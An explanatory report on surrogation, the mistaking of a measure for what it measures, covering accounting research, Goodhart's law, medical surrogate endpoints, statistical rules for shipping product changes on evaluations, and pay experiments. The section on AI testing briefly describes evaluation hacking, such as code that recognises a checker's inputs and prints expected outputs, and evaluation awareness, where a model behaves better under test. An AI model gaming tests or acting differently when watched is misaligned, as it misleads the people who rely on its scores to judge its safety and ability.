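# Surrogation: how measures replace what they measure, in organisations and in AI evaluation

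## What surrogation is, and how it differs from gaming a measure

Surrogation is the tendency to lose sight of what a measure stands for and treat the measure as the thing itself. The usual example is a manager whose job is to raise customer satisfaction. The company can't observe satisfaction directly, so it surveys customers and the manager watches the average score. After some months, the manager stops seeing the score as a sign of satisfaction and starts seeing it as satisfaction itself. If the score then rises because the survey went mostly to people who had just received a refund, the manager will sincerely report that customers are happier.

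Accounting researchers named the phenomenon in 2012. It can arise wherever people use numbers to make decisions, and that now includes the testing of AI models, where scores help buyers choose a model and help developers decide whether to release one.

A construct is something people want to know or improve but cannot observe directly, such as customer satisfaction, coding ability or safety. A measure is an observable number they use to represent it, such as a survey score. The measure almost never covers the whole construct, and most people who work with a measure know this when they start.

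### From surrogates to surrogation

The word goes back to Yuji Ijiri, an accounting theorist at Carnegie Mellon University. The foreword to García's *Understanding Mattessich and Ijiri* (2018) describes Ijiri's *Theory of Accounting Measurement* (1975) as a defence, based on measurement theory and logical deduction, of traditional historical-cost accounting, which values an asset at what the firm paid for it. Akinyele's *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation* (2019) quotes Ijiri as writing that the figures measurement produces "have no utility in themselves" apart from representing other objects. Ijiri gave the name surrogates to things "used to convey information about the state of something else".

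A surrogate in this sense is harmless. Every profit figure is one, and so is the needle on a fuel gauge. Tribhowan Jain, writing in *The Accounting Review*, described the same relation from the decision maker's side. A principal input is what the decision maker ultimately wants to base the decision on, and a surrogate input is one they rely on insofar as it reflects a principal. Jain wanted to know how accountants decide when two accounting methods give different income or inventory figures although nothing real differs. Someone who forgets that a surrogate matters only insofar as it reflects a principal will react to such a difference instead of discounting it.

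*Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) gave surrogation its name. Firms translate a strategy into performance measures so that managers can act on it. Ideally, managers see those measures as "imperfect proxies for intangible strategic constructs". Surrogation occurs when they instead "act as though the measures were the construct of interest". The paper explains this through attribute substitution, an idea from psychology in which people faced with a hard question answer an easier one without noticing. For example, managers trying to judge whether customers are satisfied may look up the satisfaction score and take it as the answer. The paper's two experiments supported a prediction drawn from this idea, that surrogation is most common when pay depends on a single measure.

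In a second paper, *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), Choi, Hecht and Tayler describe managers who "lose sight of" the construct and then act as though the measure were the construct. The definition therefore has two parts, a mistaken belief and the conduct that follows from it. Surrogation in the strict sense requires the mistaken belief, because the same conduct can occur without it. A salesperson on commission, for example, may act as though the sales count were all that mattered while knowing that it isn't.

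### The help desk

An example from the magazine Strategic Finance helps distinguish the belief from the behaviour that often accompanies it. A company wants good service from its IT help desk, meaning fast and reliable solutions to all technical problems. It can't measure this directly, so it rewards each technician for the number of tickets (records of individual user requests) closed per shift. The number leaves out how hard each case was and how the technician treated the user.

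One way to respond is to lie. A technician who marks open tickets as closed, or invents tickets, commits reporting distortion, because the log is false. Another way is to keep an honest log but pick the easy cases. Resetting ten forgotten passwords takes less time than fixing one failing server, so the server waits. This is operational distortion, a term the magazine takes from the accounting scholar Robert Bloomfield. People change what they do so that the measure improves without a matching gain in the construct. Both responses are gaming, and people can do either while knowing that the measure is not the construct. Surrogation sets in when the technician or the supervisor comes to believe that closing many tickets is good service, and so no longer sees the neglected server as a failure.

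Each of these can happen without the others. Suppose a conscientious technician spends the whole shift on the hardest cases, then adds invented tickets to the log to keep the bonus. The log is false, but the work is as good as ever, and the technician knows how tickets differ from service. A colleague takes only password resets, records them all truthfully, and complains that the bonus scheme is ruining the help desk. The colleague's choice of work is operational distortion, but the log is accurate and the colleague doesn't confuse tickets with service.

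Surrogation can occur without gaming. Suppose the ticketing software assigns tickets in order of arrival and closes them only when the user confirms the solution, so nobody can cherry-pick or cheat. A software update then produces a flood of trivial requests, and the number of closed tickets rises. A supervisor on a fixed salary mistakes the count for the service, concludes that service has improved, and turns down a request for a network specialist.

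The three often occur together, and gaming may cause the belief. Strategic Finance describes technicians who pick quick, easy tickets and convince themselves that the number closed is what matters most. The three are still worth distinguishing because they need different remedies. An audit of the log will catch invented tickets. Scrapping the bonus should get the grumbling colleague to return to the difficult cases immediately, but it would not affect the supervisor, who never had a bonus.

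Some evidence suggests that the supervisor's case is real. *Surrogation*, an experimental paper on the roles of measurement and cognitive effort, reports that the presence of a measure, with no pay attached, was enough to lead managers to surrogate, which gaming for money cannot explain. A brain-imaging study, *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives*, found that greater brain activity and longer response times went with less surrogation. This is only an association, but it is more consistent with a mistake that thinking can correct than with a calculated plan.

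Surrogation and gaming look similar from the outside, and writers sometimes conflate them. Akinyele describes university teachers who give higher grades towards the end of the semester because they know that student evaluations will count in their own appraisal, and says they have surrogated the evaluations for teaching effectiveness. But teachers who raise grades for that reason understand how the appraisal works. The example shows operational distortion, but not whether the teachers mistake good evaluations for effective teaching. Akinyele's example of auditors does describe surrogation, because they believe that completing the audit programme makes a good audit, without realising that the programme sets only a minimum.

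### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

People often mention surrogation alongside two older observations about measures, both from the 1970s. The first comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, for many years an adviser at the Bank of England. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, quotes Goodhart as saying that any regularity seen in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

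Steele illustrates this with wedding rings. Couples buy rings before they marry, so ring sales in April correlate with weddings in June and, at least where most parents are married, with births a year or so later. Suppose a government then restricts ring sales to slow population growth. Couples marry without rings, or have children without marrying, and the correlation between rings and births breaks down because it held only under the conditions in which the data were collected.

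The best-known version of Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern rather than Goodhart. She wrote it in 1997 about examination performance, according to FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart's Law*. AI researchers now use the law in a more technical sense. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) applies it to several distinct failures in which a metric is at first useful for improving a system, but optimising for it further becomes useless or harmful.

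Campbell's law is named after Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how governments evaluate social programmes. As Strategic Finance summarises it, the more people use a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more the indicator will tend to damage the activity it was meant to track. The second half goes further than Goodhart, because the activity suffers as well as the number. One of Campbell's examples was an experiment in Texarkana, where outside contractors gave extra teaching to children who had fallen behind. The contractors' pay depended on each pupil's gains on an achievement test, and they taught the answers to questions that were going to be on it. The scores lost their value as a sign of learning, and the children spent their lessons on a handful of test items.

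Surrogation concerns what somebody believes about a measure. Goodhart's law concerns what happens to the link between a measure and its construct under pressure, and Campbell's law adds the harm to the activity. Neither law requires anyone to hold a false belief. The couples in Steele's example, for instance, have no theory about rings. A help desk where everyone knows the ticket count has become worthless but keeps chasing it is a clear case of Goodhart's law without surrogation. Surrogation also happens without Goodhart's law, as when a supervisor confuses tickets with service at a desk where the count still tracks service closely. That confusion does no harm until the count stops tracking service. It then becomes harmful because the person whose job is to notice the problem is looking at the count.

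The Texarkana case shows that surrogation and gaming can be hard to tell apart. When the practice came to light, the contractors argued that the contract defined the goal as higher scores on that one test, so they had done what they agreed to do. This was an extreme case of surrogation if they believed the argument, and gaming if it was only a convenient defence, but the pupils' scores would look the same in either case.

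### Value capture

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's *Value Capture* (2024) describes a related change in what people care about. Value capture happens when a person has rich and subtle values, their surroundings offer a simplified, usually numerical version, and that version comes to dominate their reasoning. Nguyen tells of a couple on a long European holiday who turned down the opera because it would not give them enough steps on their fitness trackers. They need not have had any false belief about steps and health. Many people buy a tracker because they want its numbers to push them. Someone who uses a step count but checks now and then whether it is doing any good, and gives it up if not, has not been captured. Surrogation is an error about what a number represents, whereas value capture changes what a person wants and can happen even when they have the facts right.

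### The same problem in AI testing

An AI model here means a program that has learned from large amounts of data how to answer questions, write code or carry out tasks. Nobody can judge its abilities with much confidence from its inner workings, so developers test it. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. For example, a benchmark might have several hundred programming problems, with automatic checks of whether each answer works. The score is the share of problems solved, and the construct it is meant to measure is coding ability.

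Such a score can go wrong without anyone intending it. Developers gather training data from the internet, where benchmark problems and their solutions are often public. Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data. A contaminated model may reproduce an answer it seems to work out, and its score then overstates its ability. Evaluation hacking, in which the model or its developers get a high score through a loophole in the test, is closer to what the technician does by picking easy tickets. For example, a program can pass without solving the problem if it recognises the checker's inputs and prints the expected outputs.

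Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of its construct. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced the term in 1955 for psychological tests. No single result establishes construct validity. Scores on a good coding benchmark should agree with other signs of coding ability, such as whether working programmers accept the model's code, and should not depend on things unrelated to coding, such as whether the model has seen the problem before. Statistical surrogacy, which is easily confused with surrogation, is a narrower notion. A measure has this property when changes in it predict changes in the outcome of interest, regardless of what anyone believes about the measure.

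A safety evaluation tests whether a model has dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, or tends to behave badly, for instance by deceiving its users. Its results matter more than those of most benchmarks because some developers' safety policies set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which stronger safeguards are required. The construct is how the model will behave, or what it could do, once people are using it, and the measure is what it did in the test. A further difficulty is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is, or may be, under test. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its results will make it look safer than it is.

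These faults are ways in which a score can fail to reflect the construct, and a developer may know all about them. They are distinct from surrogation, which would be the developer's mistake of taking "it passed the safety tests" to mean "it is safe".

It therefore matters whether evidence about measures, be it from a laboratory, a company or an AI developer, shows a changed belief, a changed behaviour, or only a gap between measure and construct. A gap is the easiest to show, by comparing the score with a better indication of the construct and finding that they disagree. Showing changed behaviour requires comparing what people do when the measure counts with what they do when it does not, or having a record of what they did to raise it, such as the unauthorised accounts that staff of the American bank Wells Fargo opened under pressure to sell more products to each customer. A changed belief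 is the hardest to show. The strongest sign is that people keep favouring the measure after the reward for doing so has gone, or when it costs them money.

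## Statistical theory: when a measure can stand in for its target

The help-desk supervisor's case showed that relying on a measure is a mistake only when the measure fails to predict its target. This section therefore asks when a measure can safely replace its target, before the report turns to why people confuse the two. Much of the work on this question comes from medicine, where wrong answers have led to deaths.

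### How selection inflates a score

Suppose a company chooses among AI models by their score on a coding benchmark. Each score is the sum of the model's capability, which is its general coding ability, and a test-specific gain, which comes from anything that helps only on this benchmark, such as training on similar problems. Assume that capability and test-specific gain are independent and normally distributed across the available models, each with mean zero, and that capability has a variance of 1.

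If the gain has a variance of 0.25, scores have a variance of 1.25, and capability accounts for 1/1.25, or 80 per cent, of that variance. The best estimate of a model's capability is therefore 80 per cent of its score. A model that scores 2 has an expected capability of 1.6, and the remaining 0.4 is expected gain. The test isn't biased, since the gain averages zero over all models, but the gain tends to be positive for models with high scores, like the one the company is looking at.

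Now suppose developers start tuning their models to the benchmark, some heavily and others hardly at all, and the variance of the gain rises to 1. Capability now accounts for only half the variance in scores, so a score of 2 implies an expected capability of 1.0. Scores are also more spread out, which makes a 2 less exceptional, but expected capability falls even after adjusting for that. A model two standard deviations above the average score had an expected capability of 1.79 before the tuning and has 1.41 after it.

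Unequal tuning causes the damage. If every model gained the same half point, the ranking would not change and the company could subtract the half point.

A buyer who has surrogated reads the score of 2 as capability, and overestimates by 0.4 before the tuning and by 1.0 after it. A careful buyer who worked out the 80 per cent rule on last year's models is right before the tuning but overestimates by 0.6 after it. This second buyer knows that a benchmark score isn't capability but is using an out-of-date variance, and only a new comparison of scores with capability would reveal the mistake.

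### Kinds of Goodhart failure

Manheim and Garrabrant classify failures under Goodhart's law by mechanism. The selection example is one they call regressional Goodhart: anyone who selects on an imperfect proxy also selects for the error in it. Every inexact measure has this problem, but it is fairly mild. The model with the highest score is still the best choice, though it is not as good as it looks. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents that are part of the world they act in, says this kind seems the easiest to beat because Bayes' rule supplies the correction, which in the selection example was to multiply the score by 0.8.

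The mildness depends on the normal distribution, though. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses the same model, in which the measure equals the goal plus an error, but varies the shape of the error. The effect is very weak with normal errors but can be much worse with errors that follow a power law, under which extreme values are far more common. If the error has a thicker tail than the goal, very high scores come mostly from very large errors, and the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. A benchmark might behave like this if a few models had memorised most of the answers.

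In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the measure into a range where nobody has checked its relationship to the target. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind speed, which varies with height differently near the ground than above the atmospheric boundary layer, so a rule learned at low altitude fails higher up. Extremal Goodhart is harder to foresee than regressional Goodhart because the old data show no sign of the change.

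Causal Goodhart arises when somebody acts on the system instead of only selecting from it. A teacher who alters pupils' marks raises the measure without adding learning. In a subtler case, scores on two tests correlate partly because some pupils are better at taking tests. If the teacher trains everyone in test-taking, pupils differ less in that skill, and the two scores correlate less.

Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with goals of its own. In the standard example, which may be a legend, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

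The fall from 1.6 to 1.0 in the selection example combines two of these mechanisms. The arithmetic is still regressional, with more noise, but the noise grew because developers tuned their models. A developer who tunes a model because buyers reward high scores is like the cobra breeder, and has found a factor that raises the measure and used to vary little.

### Surrogate endpoints and the CAST trial

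In medicine, the causal kind matters most, because a drug is an intervention. Doctors want to know whether a treatment helps patients feel better, function better or live longer, but finding out can take years and thousands of patients. Trials therefore often use a surrogate endpoint, a substitute that researchers can measure sooner or more cheaply. In cancer trials, for example, tumour shrinkage may stand in for survival.

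The biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal standard in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). A response counts as a surrogate if a test of whether the treatment affects it is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true endpoint. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, explain that the surrogate has to predict the true endpoint, and that a treatment effect on the surrogate has to bring about an effect on the endpoint. The demanding condition is that once the surrogate's value is known, knowing which treatment the patient received does not improve the prediction, so the surrogate has to capture the treatment's whole effect on the endpoint. Prentice described the criterion as "rather restrictive".

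In the same year, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) showed that a plausible surrogate can fail. People who have extra, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so suppressing those beats looked like a way to save lives. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) describes how investigators first gave 2,309 patients one or more of three drugs to see whether the beats were suppressed. The surrogate responded in 1,727 patients (75 per cent), and only these patients entered the main comparison, where they were randomly assigned to a drug or a placebo.

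After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7 per cent), against 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0 per cent). Non-fatal cardiac arrests and deaths from arrhythmia, which the drugs were meant to prevent, were 3.6 times as common on the drugs. The investigators stopped that part of the trial. In the final count, as summarised in Journal Watch, 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs had died, against 26 of 743 on placebo.

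CAST is evidence about a measure, not about surrogation. The investigators, at least, had not confused suppressing the beats with reducing deaths, since they ran the trial to find out whether one would lead to the other.

### How a good surrogate can point the wrong way

Statisticians call it the surrogate paradox when a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) lists the ways this can arise. The treatment may harm patients by a route that bypasses the surrogate. An unmeasured factor may affect both the surrogate and the outcome, so that they move together without one driving the other. Or the treatment may improve the surrogate in some patients while the outcome depends on the surrogate in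 different patients.

The surrogate paradox can occur even when the surrogate causes the outcome and the drug works through the surrogate alone. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) gives a numerical example, originally from Chen and colleagues. The figures are invented, with antiarrhythmic drugs in mind. In the example, there are two types of patients, which doctors can't tell apart.

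| Type | Share of patients | Steady rhythm without drug | Steady rhythm with drug | Survival if rhythm is irregular | Survival if rhythm is steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent on rhythm | 30% | 98% | 79% | 0% | 98% |
| Barely dependent on rhythm | 70% | 2% | 99% | 98% | 99% |

The drug lowers overall survival by 4.9 percentage points, even though it raises the share of patients with a steady rhythm by 62.2 points and a steady rhythm raises survival by 30.1 points on average. Multiplying those two effects would wrongly predict a large gain in survival. In the larger group, the drug steadies patients' hearts, but nearly all of them would have lived anyway, so their survival rises by only about one point. In the smaller group, survival depends on a steady rhythm, and the drug disturbs the rhythm of some patients, cutting the group's survival from 96 to 77 per cent.

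Knowing that the surrogate helps on average is therefore not enough. Yin and colleagues derive a minimum size for the surrogate's effect on the outcome, which researchers can calculate from data they have. If the effect is above that threshold and the drug works only through the surrogate, the paradox cannot occur. For the invented drug, the threshold is 37.2 points and the actual effect is only 30.1, so doctors who did the calculation would have had reason not to trust the surrogate.

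Another approach uses many past trials that measured both the surrogate and the true endpoint. Researchers can plot each trial as a point, with the treatment's effect on the surrogate on one axis and its effect on the endpoint on the other. The closer the points lie to a line, the better the effect on the surrogate predicts the effect on the endpoint. Weir and Taylor distinguish this trial-level association from patient-level association, which is whether patients with better surrogate values do better. They quote guidance from NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the British health service, that patient-level association alone "is not sufficient". Researchers can also use the trials to estimate the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest improvement in the surrogate from which they can infer some improvement in the endpoint.

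### Releasing a change on an evaluation alone

Companies that build products on language models face the same choice. Before releasing a new prompt or model, a team can run a quick evaluation on a set of test tasks, or it can run an A/B test, which gives the change to a random share of users and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone*, Schultzberg (2026), who works at Spotify, asks when the evaluation makes the A/B test unnecessary. He applies the medical theory, treating each product change as a trial.

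The running example is an AI support agent. The evaluation measures whether each sampled reply correctly resolves the ticket. The outcome that matters is whether the customer's problem stays resolved for seven days without a hand-off to a human or further contact.

Teams usually validate an evaluation by checking that its verdicts agree with human judgements of individual outputs, or that it ranks models as people would. Neither check bears directly on the decision to release. To make that decision, a team needs to know whether changes that raise the evaluation score also tend to improve the outcome. This form of statistical surrogacy is called trial-level surrogacy.

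Schultzberg proves that trial-level surrogacy and Prentice's criterion, which applies at the level of the individual user or patient, are independent of each other. Suppose each of a series of product changes raises the evaluation score by either 1 or 2 points. Within each change, the score accounts for the whole effect on users, so it meets Prentice's criterion. But in half the changes a higher score helps users, in the other half it harms them, and a team couldn't tell which from the size of the gain. A team that relied on the score to choose changes would do no better than chance.

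Conversely, suppose every change moves the average score and the average outcome by the same amount, but each user's score is noisy. The evaluation then perfectly predicts each change's effect on the average outcome. But Prentice's criterion fails within a change, because a user's noisy score doesn't capture everything the change did, and knowing which version the user had still improves the forecast of their outcome.

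### Ship, test or kill

Schultzberg's rule starts from the risk a team will accept, say 10 per cent. If a change's evaluation result implies at most a 10 per cent chance that it fails to improve the outcome, the team releases it without an A/B test. If the result implies at most a 10 per cent chance that the change would improve the outcome, the team drops it. The team runs an A/B test on any other change.

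Turning this into numbers takes a model, and Schultzberg chooses the simplest, in which the true effects of past and future changes follow a joint normal distribution. In the support-agent example, the average change raises the evaluation score by 0.5 percentage points and true resolution by 0.05 points. The squared correlation between the two effects is 0.6, and a single evaluation result has a standard error of 1 point. The best forecast for a new change is then

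expected effect on resolution = 0.05 + 0.093 × (measured evaluation gain − 0.5).

A measured gain of 2.94 points gives a forecast of about 0.28 points, with a standard deviation of about 0.22, which leaves a 10 per cent chance that the true effect is zero or worse. So 2.94 is the threshold for shipping, and the threshold for killing is −3.02. With these settings and a squared correlation of 0.6, which many people would call strong, the team ships 14 per cent of changes, kills 6 per cent, and still needs an A/B test for the other 80 per cent.

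The factor 0.093 includes the same correction for noise as the selection example. The true evaluation gains have a variance of 4 and the noise adds 1, so the team should treat only 80 per cent of any measured difference from the average as real. A noisier evaluation raises the shipping threshold, to 5.18 if the standard error doubles to 2 points.

These thresholds assume that the team knows the averages and correlations exactly, but in practice it has to estimate them from past changes. In simulations with a 5 per cent risk target, 20 per cent of teams with 100 past changes had a rule whose risk exceeded the target, compared with 6 per cent of teams with 400.

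### Noise and biased judges

Noise in evaluations and outcome measurements can make the relationship between them look weaker than it is, so a team that finds only a weak relationship in its launch records could be wrong to conclude that the evaluation is useless. In the support-agent example, 80 per cent of the variance in measured evaluation gains reflects real differences between changes, but only half the variance in measured outcomes does, because A/B tests are noisy too. The observed squared correlation is the true one, 0.6, multiplied by both fractions, which gives 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24.

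The remedy is to subtract the known noise from the variances before computing the correlation. This works well on average in Schultzberg's simulations, but it requires the errors in the two measurements to be unrelated. The errors will probably be related if the team scores the same user sessions for both the evaluation and the outcome. When the errors had a correlation of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.6 was estimated at 0.98, and the share of shipped changes that failed to help rose to 11.6 per cent, above the promised maximum of 10.

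A larger sample does not remove bias in the evaluation. Many evaluations use a language model as the judge. If the judge is equally accurate on the old and new versions, its mistakes only shrink the measured difference. But suppose it passes 90 per cent of good replies from the old version and 87 per cent from the new one, perhaps because it scores the new style lower, and correctly rejects 95 per cent of bad replies from both. If the true share of good replies rises from 63 to 65 per cent, the judge will pass 58.55 per cent of the old replies and 58.30 per cent of the new ones, so a real improvement of 2 percentage points appears as a loss of a quarter of a point. Adding test tasks would only make the team more confident in the false conclusion that the new version is worse. It helps to have people label a sample of replies from both versions and to measure the judge's accuracy on each.

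### The Upworthy headlines

Schultzberg's one test on real data uses the archive of Upworthy, a media site that showed different headlines for the same article to randomly chosen readers. After exclusions, the analysis covers 183 headline changes. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get, and the outcome was the share of readers who clicked.

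Both measurements were fairly precise, yet the squared correlation after correction for noise was only 0.023. At a 10 per cent risk, the rule's threshold for shipping a change was 134 points, but the largest possible gain was 100. No change could be shipped under the rule, so all of them went to an A/B test. This is the appropriate result for a cautious rule when the measure is uninformative.

This result can't be generalised to all AI evaluations, because the judge rated clarity while the outcome was clicks, and a headline can attract clicks by being unclear. Schultzberg chose this mismatch to separate how precisely a measure is taken from how well it predicts. The changes also fell into ten types with 9 to 27 cases each, too few to establish or rule out a relationship within any type. The example shows that a precise measure can be useless for predicting an outcome, but no one has yet shown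 on a real set of product changes that the rule can be used to ship any of them safely.

### Why the rule needs audits

Once a team starts using such a rule, it stops collecting some of the data that justified the rule. In the support-agent example, the team now runs A/B tests only on changes with measured gains between −3.02 and 2.94 points. It doesn't observe outcomes for the changes it ships on the evaluation alone, which are the ones the 10 per cent promise covers. Schultzberg proves that the remaining data are compatible with any failure rate among those changes, from 0 to 100 per cent.

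The solution is a randomised audit. The team takes a random sample of the changes it would have shipped anyway and A/B tests them alongside the release. Because the sample is random, it is representative of all the shipped changes.

In a simulation, true evaluation gains beyond 2 points start to lower the outcome partway through, as might happen if developers had found ways to please the judge that did nothing for customers. Manheim and Garrabrant would call this an adversarial failure. Without audits, 31 per cent of changes shipped after that point failed to help, about three times the promised maximum, and the team caught the problem in only 1.7 per cent of runs by monitoring the ordinary A/B tests. When the team audited 40 per cent of shipped changes, it caught the problem in 96 per cent of runs, typically within three or four rounds of decisions.

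### When the next change is unlike the last

Every figure above depends on the assumption that the next change comes from the same population as the past ones. Schultzberg calls this the strongest assumption in the paper. Medicine relies on similar assumptions, and *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) notes that researchers often leave them unstated even though they cannot be tested with data.

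Pooling different kinds of changes can produce a strong correlation between an evaluation and an outcome, even if the evaluation predicts nothing within each kind. Suppose minor prompt edits all have small effects on both the evaluation and the outcome, while model replacements have large effects on both. The difference between the two groups can then produce a strong correlation in the pooled data. Schultzberg constructs a case in which the squared correlation is zero in each of two groups and 0.81 in the pool. Comparisons of benchmarks across very different AI models are an extreme version of this. A benchmark may reliably separate weak models from strong ones and still be no help in choosing between two versions of the same model.

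A team can define its groups in advance and keep them separate, but it may not know about all of them. In one simulation, a fifth of the changes came from a hidden group with a weaker link between evaluation and outcome. The estimated correlation was about right for the mixture, but 26 per cent of shipped changes failed to help, compared with a promised maximum of 10 per cent.

The same difficulty arose with CAST's own result. All the patients in the trial had had a heart attack in the previous two years. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 medical review, argues that doctors overextended the result by applying it to people with quite different heart conditions, for whom there were no direct data.

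If people at a company made past changes to improve the product, those changes can show that a score predicts the outcome. Once the score decides what ships, people have a reason to make changes just to raise it. These new changes may differ from the old ones, in which case the past data give little evidence that the score still predicts the outcome.

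## Experiments on pay and on the mere presence of a measure

A manager who knows that a survey score is noisy and easy to game may still, when busy, treat it as if it were customer satisfaction itself. The usual explanation is attribute substitution, in which people answer an easier question in place of a hard one without noticing. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick set out this idea in *Representativeness Revisited* (2002).

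Strack, Martin and Schwarz (1988) asked college students how happy they were with their lives and how many dates they had had in the past month. The two answers were almost uncorrelated when the happiness question came first, but the correlation was 0.66 when the dating question came first. Apparently, students who had just counted their dates were still thinking about their love life, and answered the question about life in general with how they felt about that.

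Substitution requires three conditions: the target, which is the thing the question is about, is hard to assess; something related to it comes to mind easily; and the person doesn't catch the swap through slower, more deliberate thinking. A manager who has to judge customer satisfaction will often meet the first two, because thousands of customers each have their own opinion, while the survey score is on a screen in the office. A manager who thinks "the score is all I have, so I'll go by the score" doesn't meet the third condition and has not surrogated, because they knowingly chose to use the score.

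Kahneman had already tested the idea with Amos Tversky in 1973. They gave psychology graduate students a sketch of a fictional student, Tom W., who liked order, wrote dull prose and had little interest in other people. One group ranked nine fields of study by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each, and another ranked them by how likely he was to be studying each. The sketch fitted the small fields best, and the students had reason to think it unreliable, so the second group should have relied mainly on the size of each field. But the two groups' average rankings had a correlation of 0.97, because the second group had judged likelihood by resemblance.

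That task did not reward students for judging by resemblance, so they cannot have been gaming it. Kahneman also held that people who notice a substitution correct their answer or drop it. This suggests a way to tell surrogation from gaming. Pointing out the gap between score and satisfaction should change the mind of a manager who has surrogated, but a manager who is gaming the score already knows about the gap.

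### One paid measure or several

Choi and colleagues applied this theory to pay. If a manager's pay depends on the survey score alone, the score is the first thing that comes to mind when the manager thinks about satisfaction. If it depends on the survey score, repeat purchases and the number of complaints, no single figure is so prominent, and when the figures conflict the manager has to think about what they are all meant to measure. The researchers therefore predicted that surrogation would be worst when pay depended on a single measure, and both of their experiments supported this. Using several measures reduced the extra surrogation that came with pay, but the experiments did not show that it eliminated surrogation altogether.

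But a manager who never confuses the score with satisfaction could produce the same pattern. Suppose a manager can fund one of two projects (the figures are invented). Sending the survey only to satisfied customers would raise the survey score by 10 points and leave repeat purchases unchanged. Faster repairs would raise both by 6 points. A manager paid on the survey score alone earns more from the first project. A manager paid on the average of the two measures gets 5 points from the first and 6 from the second, so funds the repairs. The second pay scheme leads to a better decision, even though neither manager has a false belief.

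### A bonus for cheaper water

This self-interest objection applies especially to a later experiment by Akinyele, who compared people paid according to a measure with people on fixed pay. Akinyele recruited 80 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short online tasks for money. Each participant played the general manager of a fictional water treatment plant and had to cut costs by changing the chemicals it used. A consultant had proposed nine options, each listed with its cost saving and the percentage by which it would reduce water quality. All nine kept the water within the acceptable range, but participants read that lower quality could seriously affect people who were very old, very young or in poor health.

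Everyone received $2.50 for taking part. Half also received a fixed 100,000 lira in the experiment's currency, worth $5, while the other half received 20 per cent of what the plant saved. The options were numbered from 1 to 9, and Akinyele counted a higher choice as more surrogation.

Participants on the bonus chose option 6.98 on average, and those on fixed pay chose 4.56. The gap is about one standard deviation, which is large for an experiment of this kind, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand tries.

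Akinyele also varied the culture of the organisation. Half the participants read that the city council was rigid and wanted the largest possible savings, regardless of the consultant's warnings, as long as the water met the standard. The other half read that the council was flexible and would consider the warnings. Akinyele expected more surrogation under the rigid council. Participants clearly noticed how the council was described, as their average agreement that it was controlling was 6.35 in the first group and 2.58 in the second. Yet their choices barely differed, averaging 6.03 under the rigid council and 5.58 under the flexible one. The bonus also had nearly the same effect under both, raising the average choice by 2.35 options in one case and 2.50 in the other.

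This is weak evidence that culture makes no difference, because there were only 40 people under each council and the figures are compatible with a true gap of up to about one and a half options. Akinyele suggests that participants may not have absorbed the culture of an organisation they had only read about, or that the money on offer outweighed its influence.

The paper attributes the effect of pay to inattentional blindness, which is the failure to see something in plain view while concentrating on something else. For instance, a driver watching a red light may miss a pedestrian. On this account, participants offered the bonus concentrated on the savings and overlooked the water.

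Alternatively, participants may just have wanted the money, since higher options paid more and no real person was going to drink the water. Even people who cared about both the bonus and the water could easily average 6.98, because they would stop short of option 9 but go higher than they would without a bonus. Akinyele reports checks on whether participants understood their pay and the council's culture, but none on whether they had noticed the loss of quality. Such a check would have helped separate the two explanations, because only participants who knowingly gave up quality for money should remember the loss.

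Akinyele writes that managers may surrogate "consciously or subconsciously", and that they do so consciously when they are interested only in their own metrics. In this report's terms, conscious surrogation of this kind is operational distortion.

Two features of the task make it even harder to interpret the result as surrogation. First, cost savings are not a measure of water quality. At the help desk, the ticket count is supposed to represent good service, so someone can mistake the count for the service. In Sparky City, savings and water quality are separate goals, each with its own figure, and a participant who picks option 8 has traded one for the other. Second, under the rigid council, the employer had asked for large savings within the standard, so a participant who chose them may have been following orders.

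The fixed-pay group is also hard to use as a comparison. People picking at random from nine options would average 5, with a standard deviation of about 2.6. The fixed-pay group averaged 4.56, with a standard deviation of about 2.5, which is hard to distinguish from random choice. Some may have considered the water carefully, and others may have clicked on anything because their pay was the same whatever they chose. The experiment shows that a bonus moves choices towards whatever earns it, but it doesn't show what participants believed.

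### Separating the mistake from the money

As long as a measure pays, self-interest and surrogation predict the same behaviour. They come apart only when the pay changes.

| Pay arrangement | A manager who only wants money | A manager who has surrogated |
|---|---|---|
| Pay rises with the measure | Favours the measure | Favours the measure |
| Pay is fixed | Has no reason to favour it | Still favours the measure |
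| Favouring the measure costs money | Avoids it | Still favours it, at least until the cost prompts a second look |

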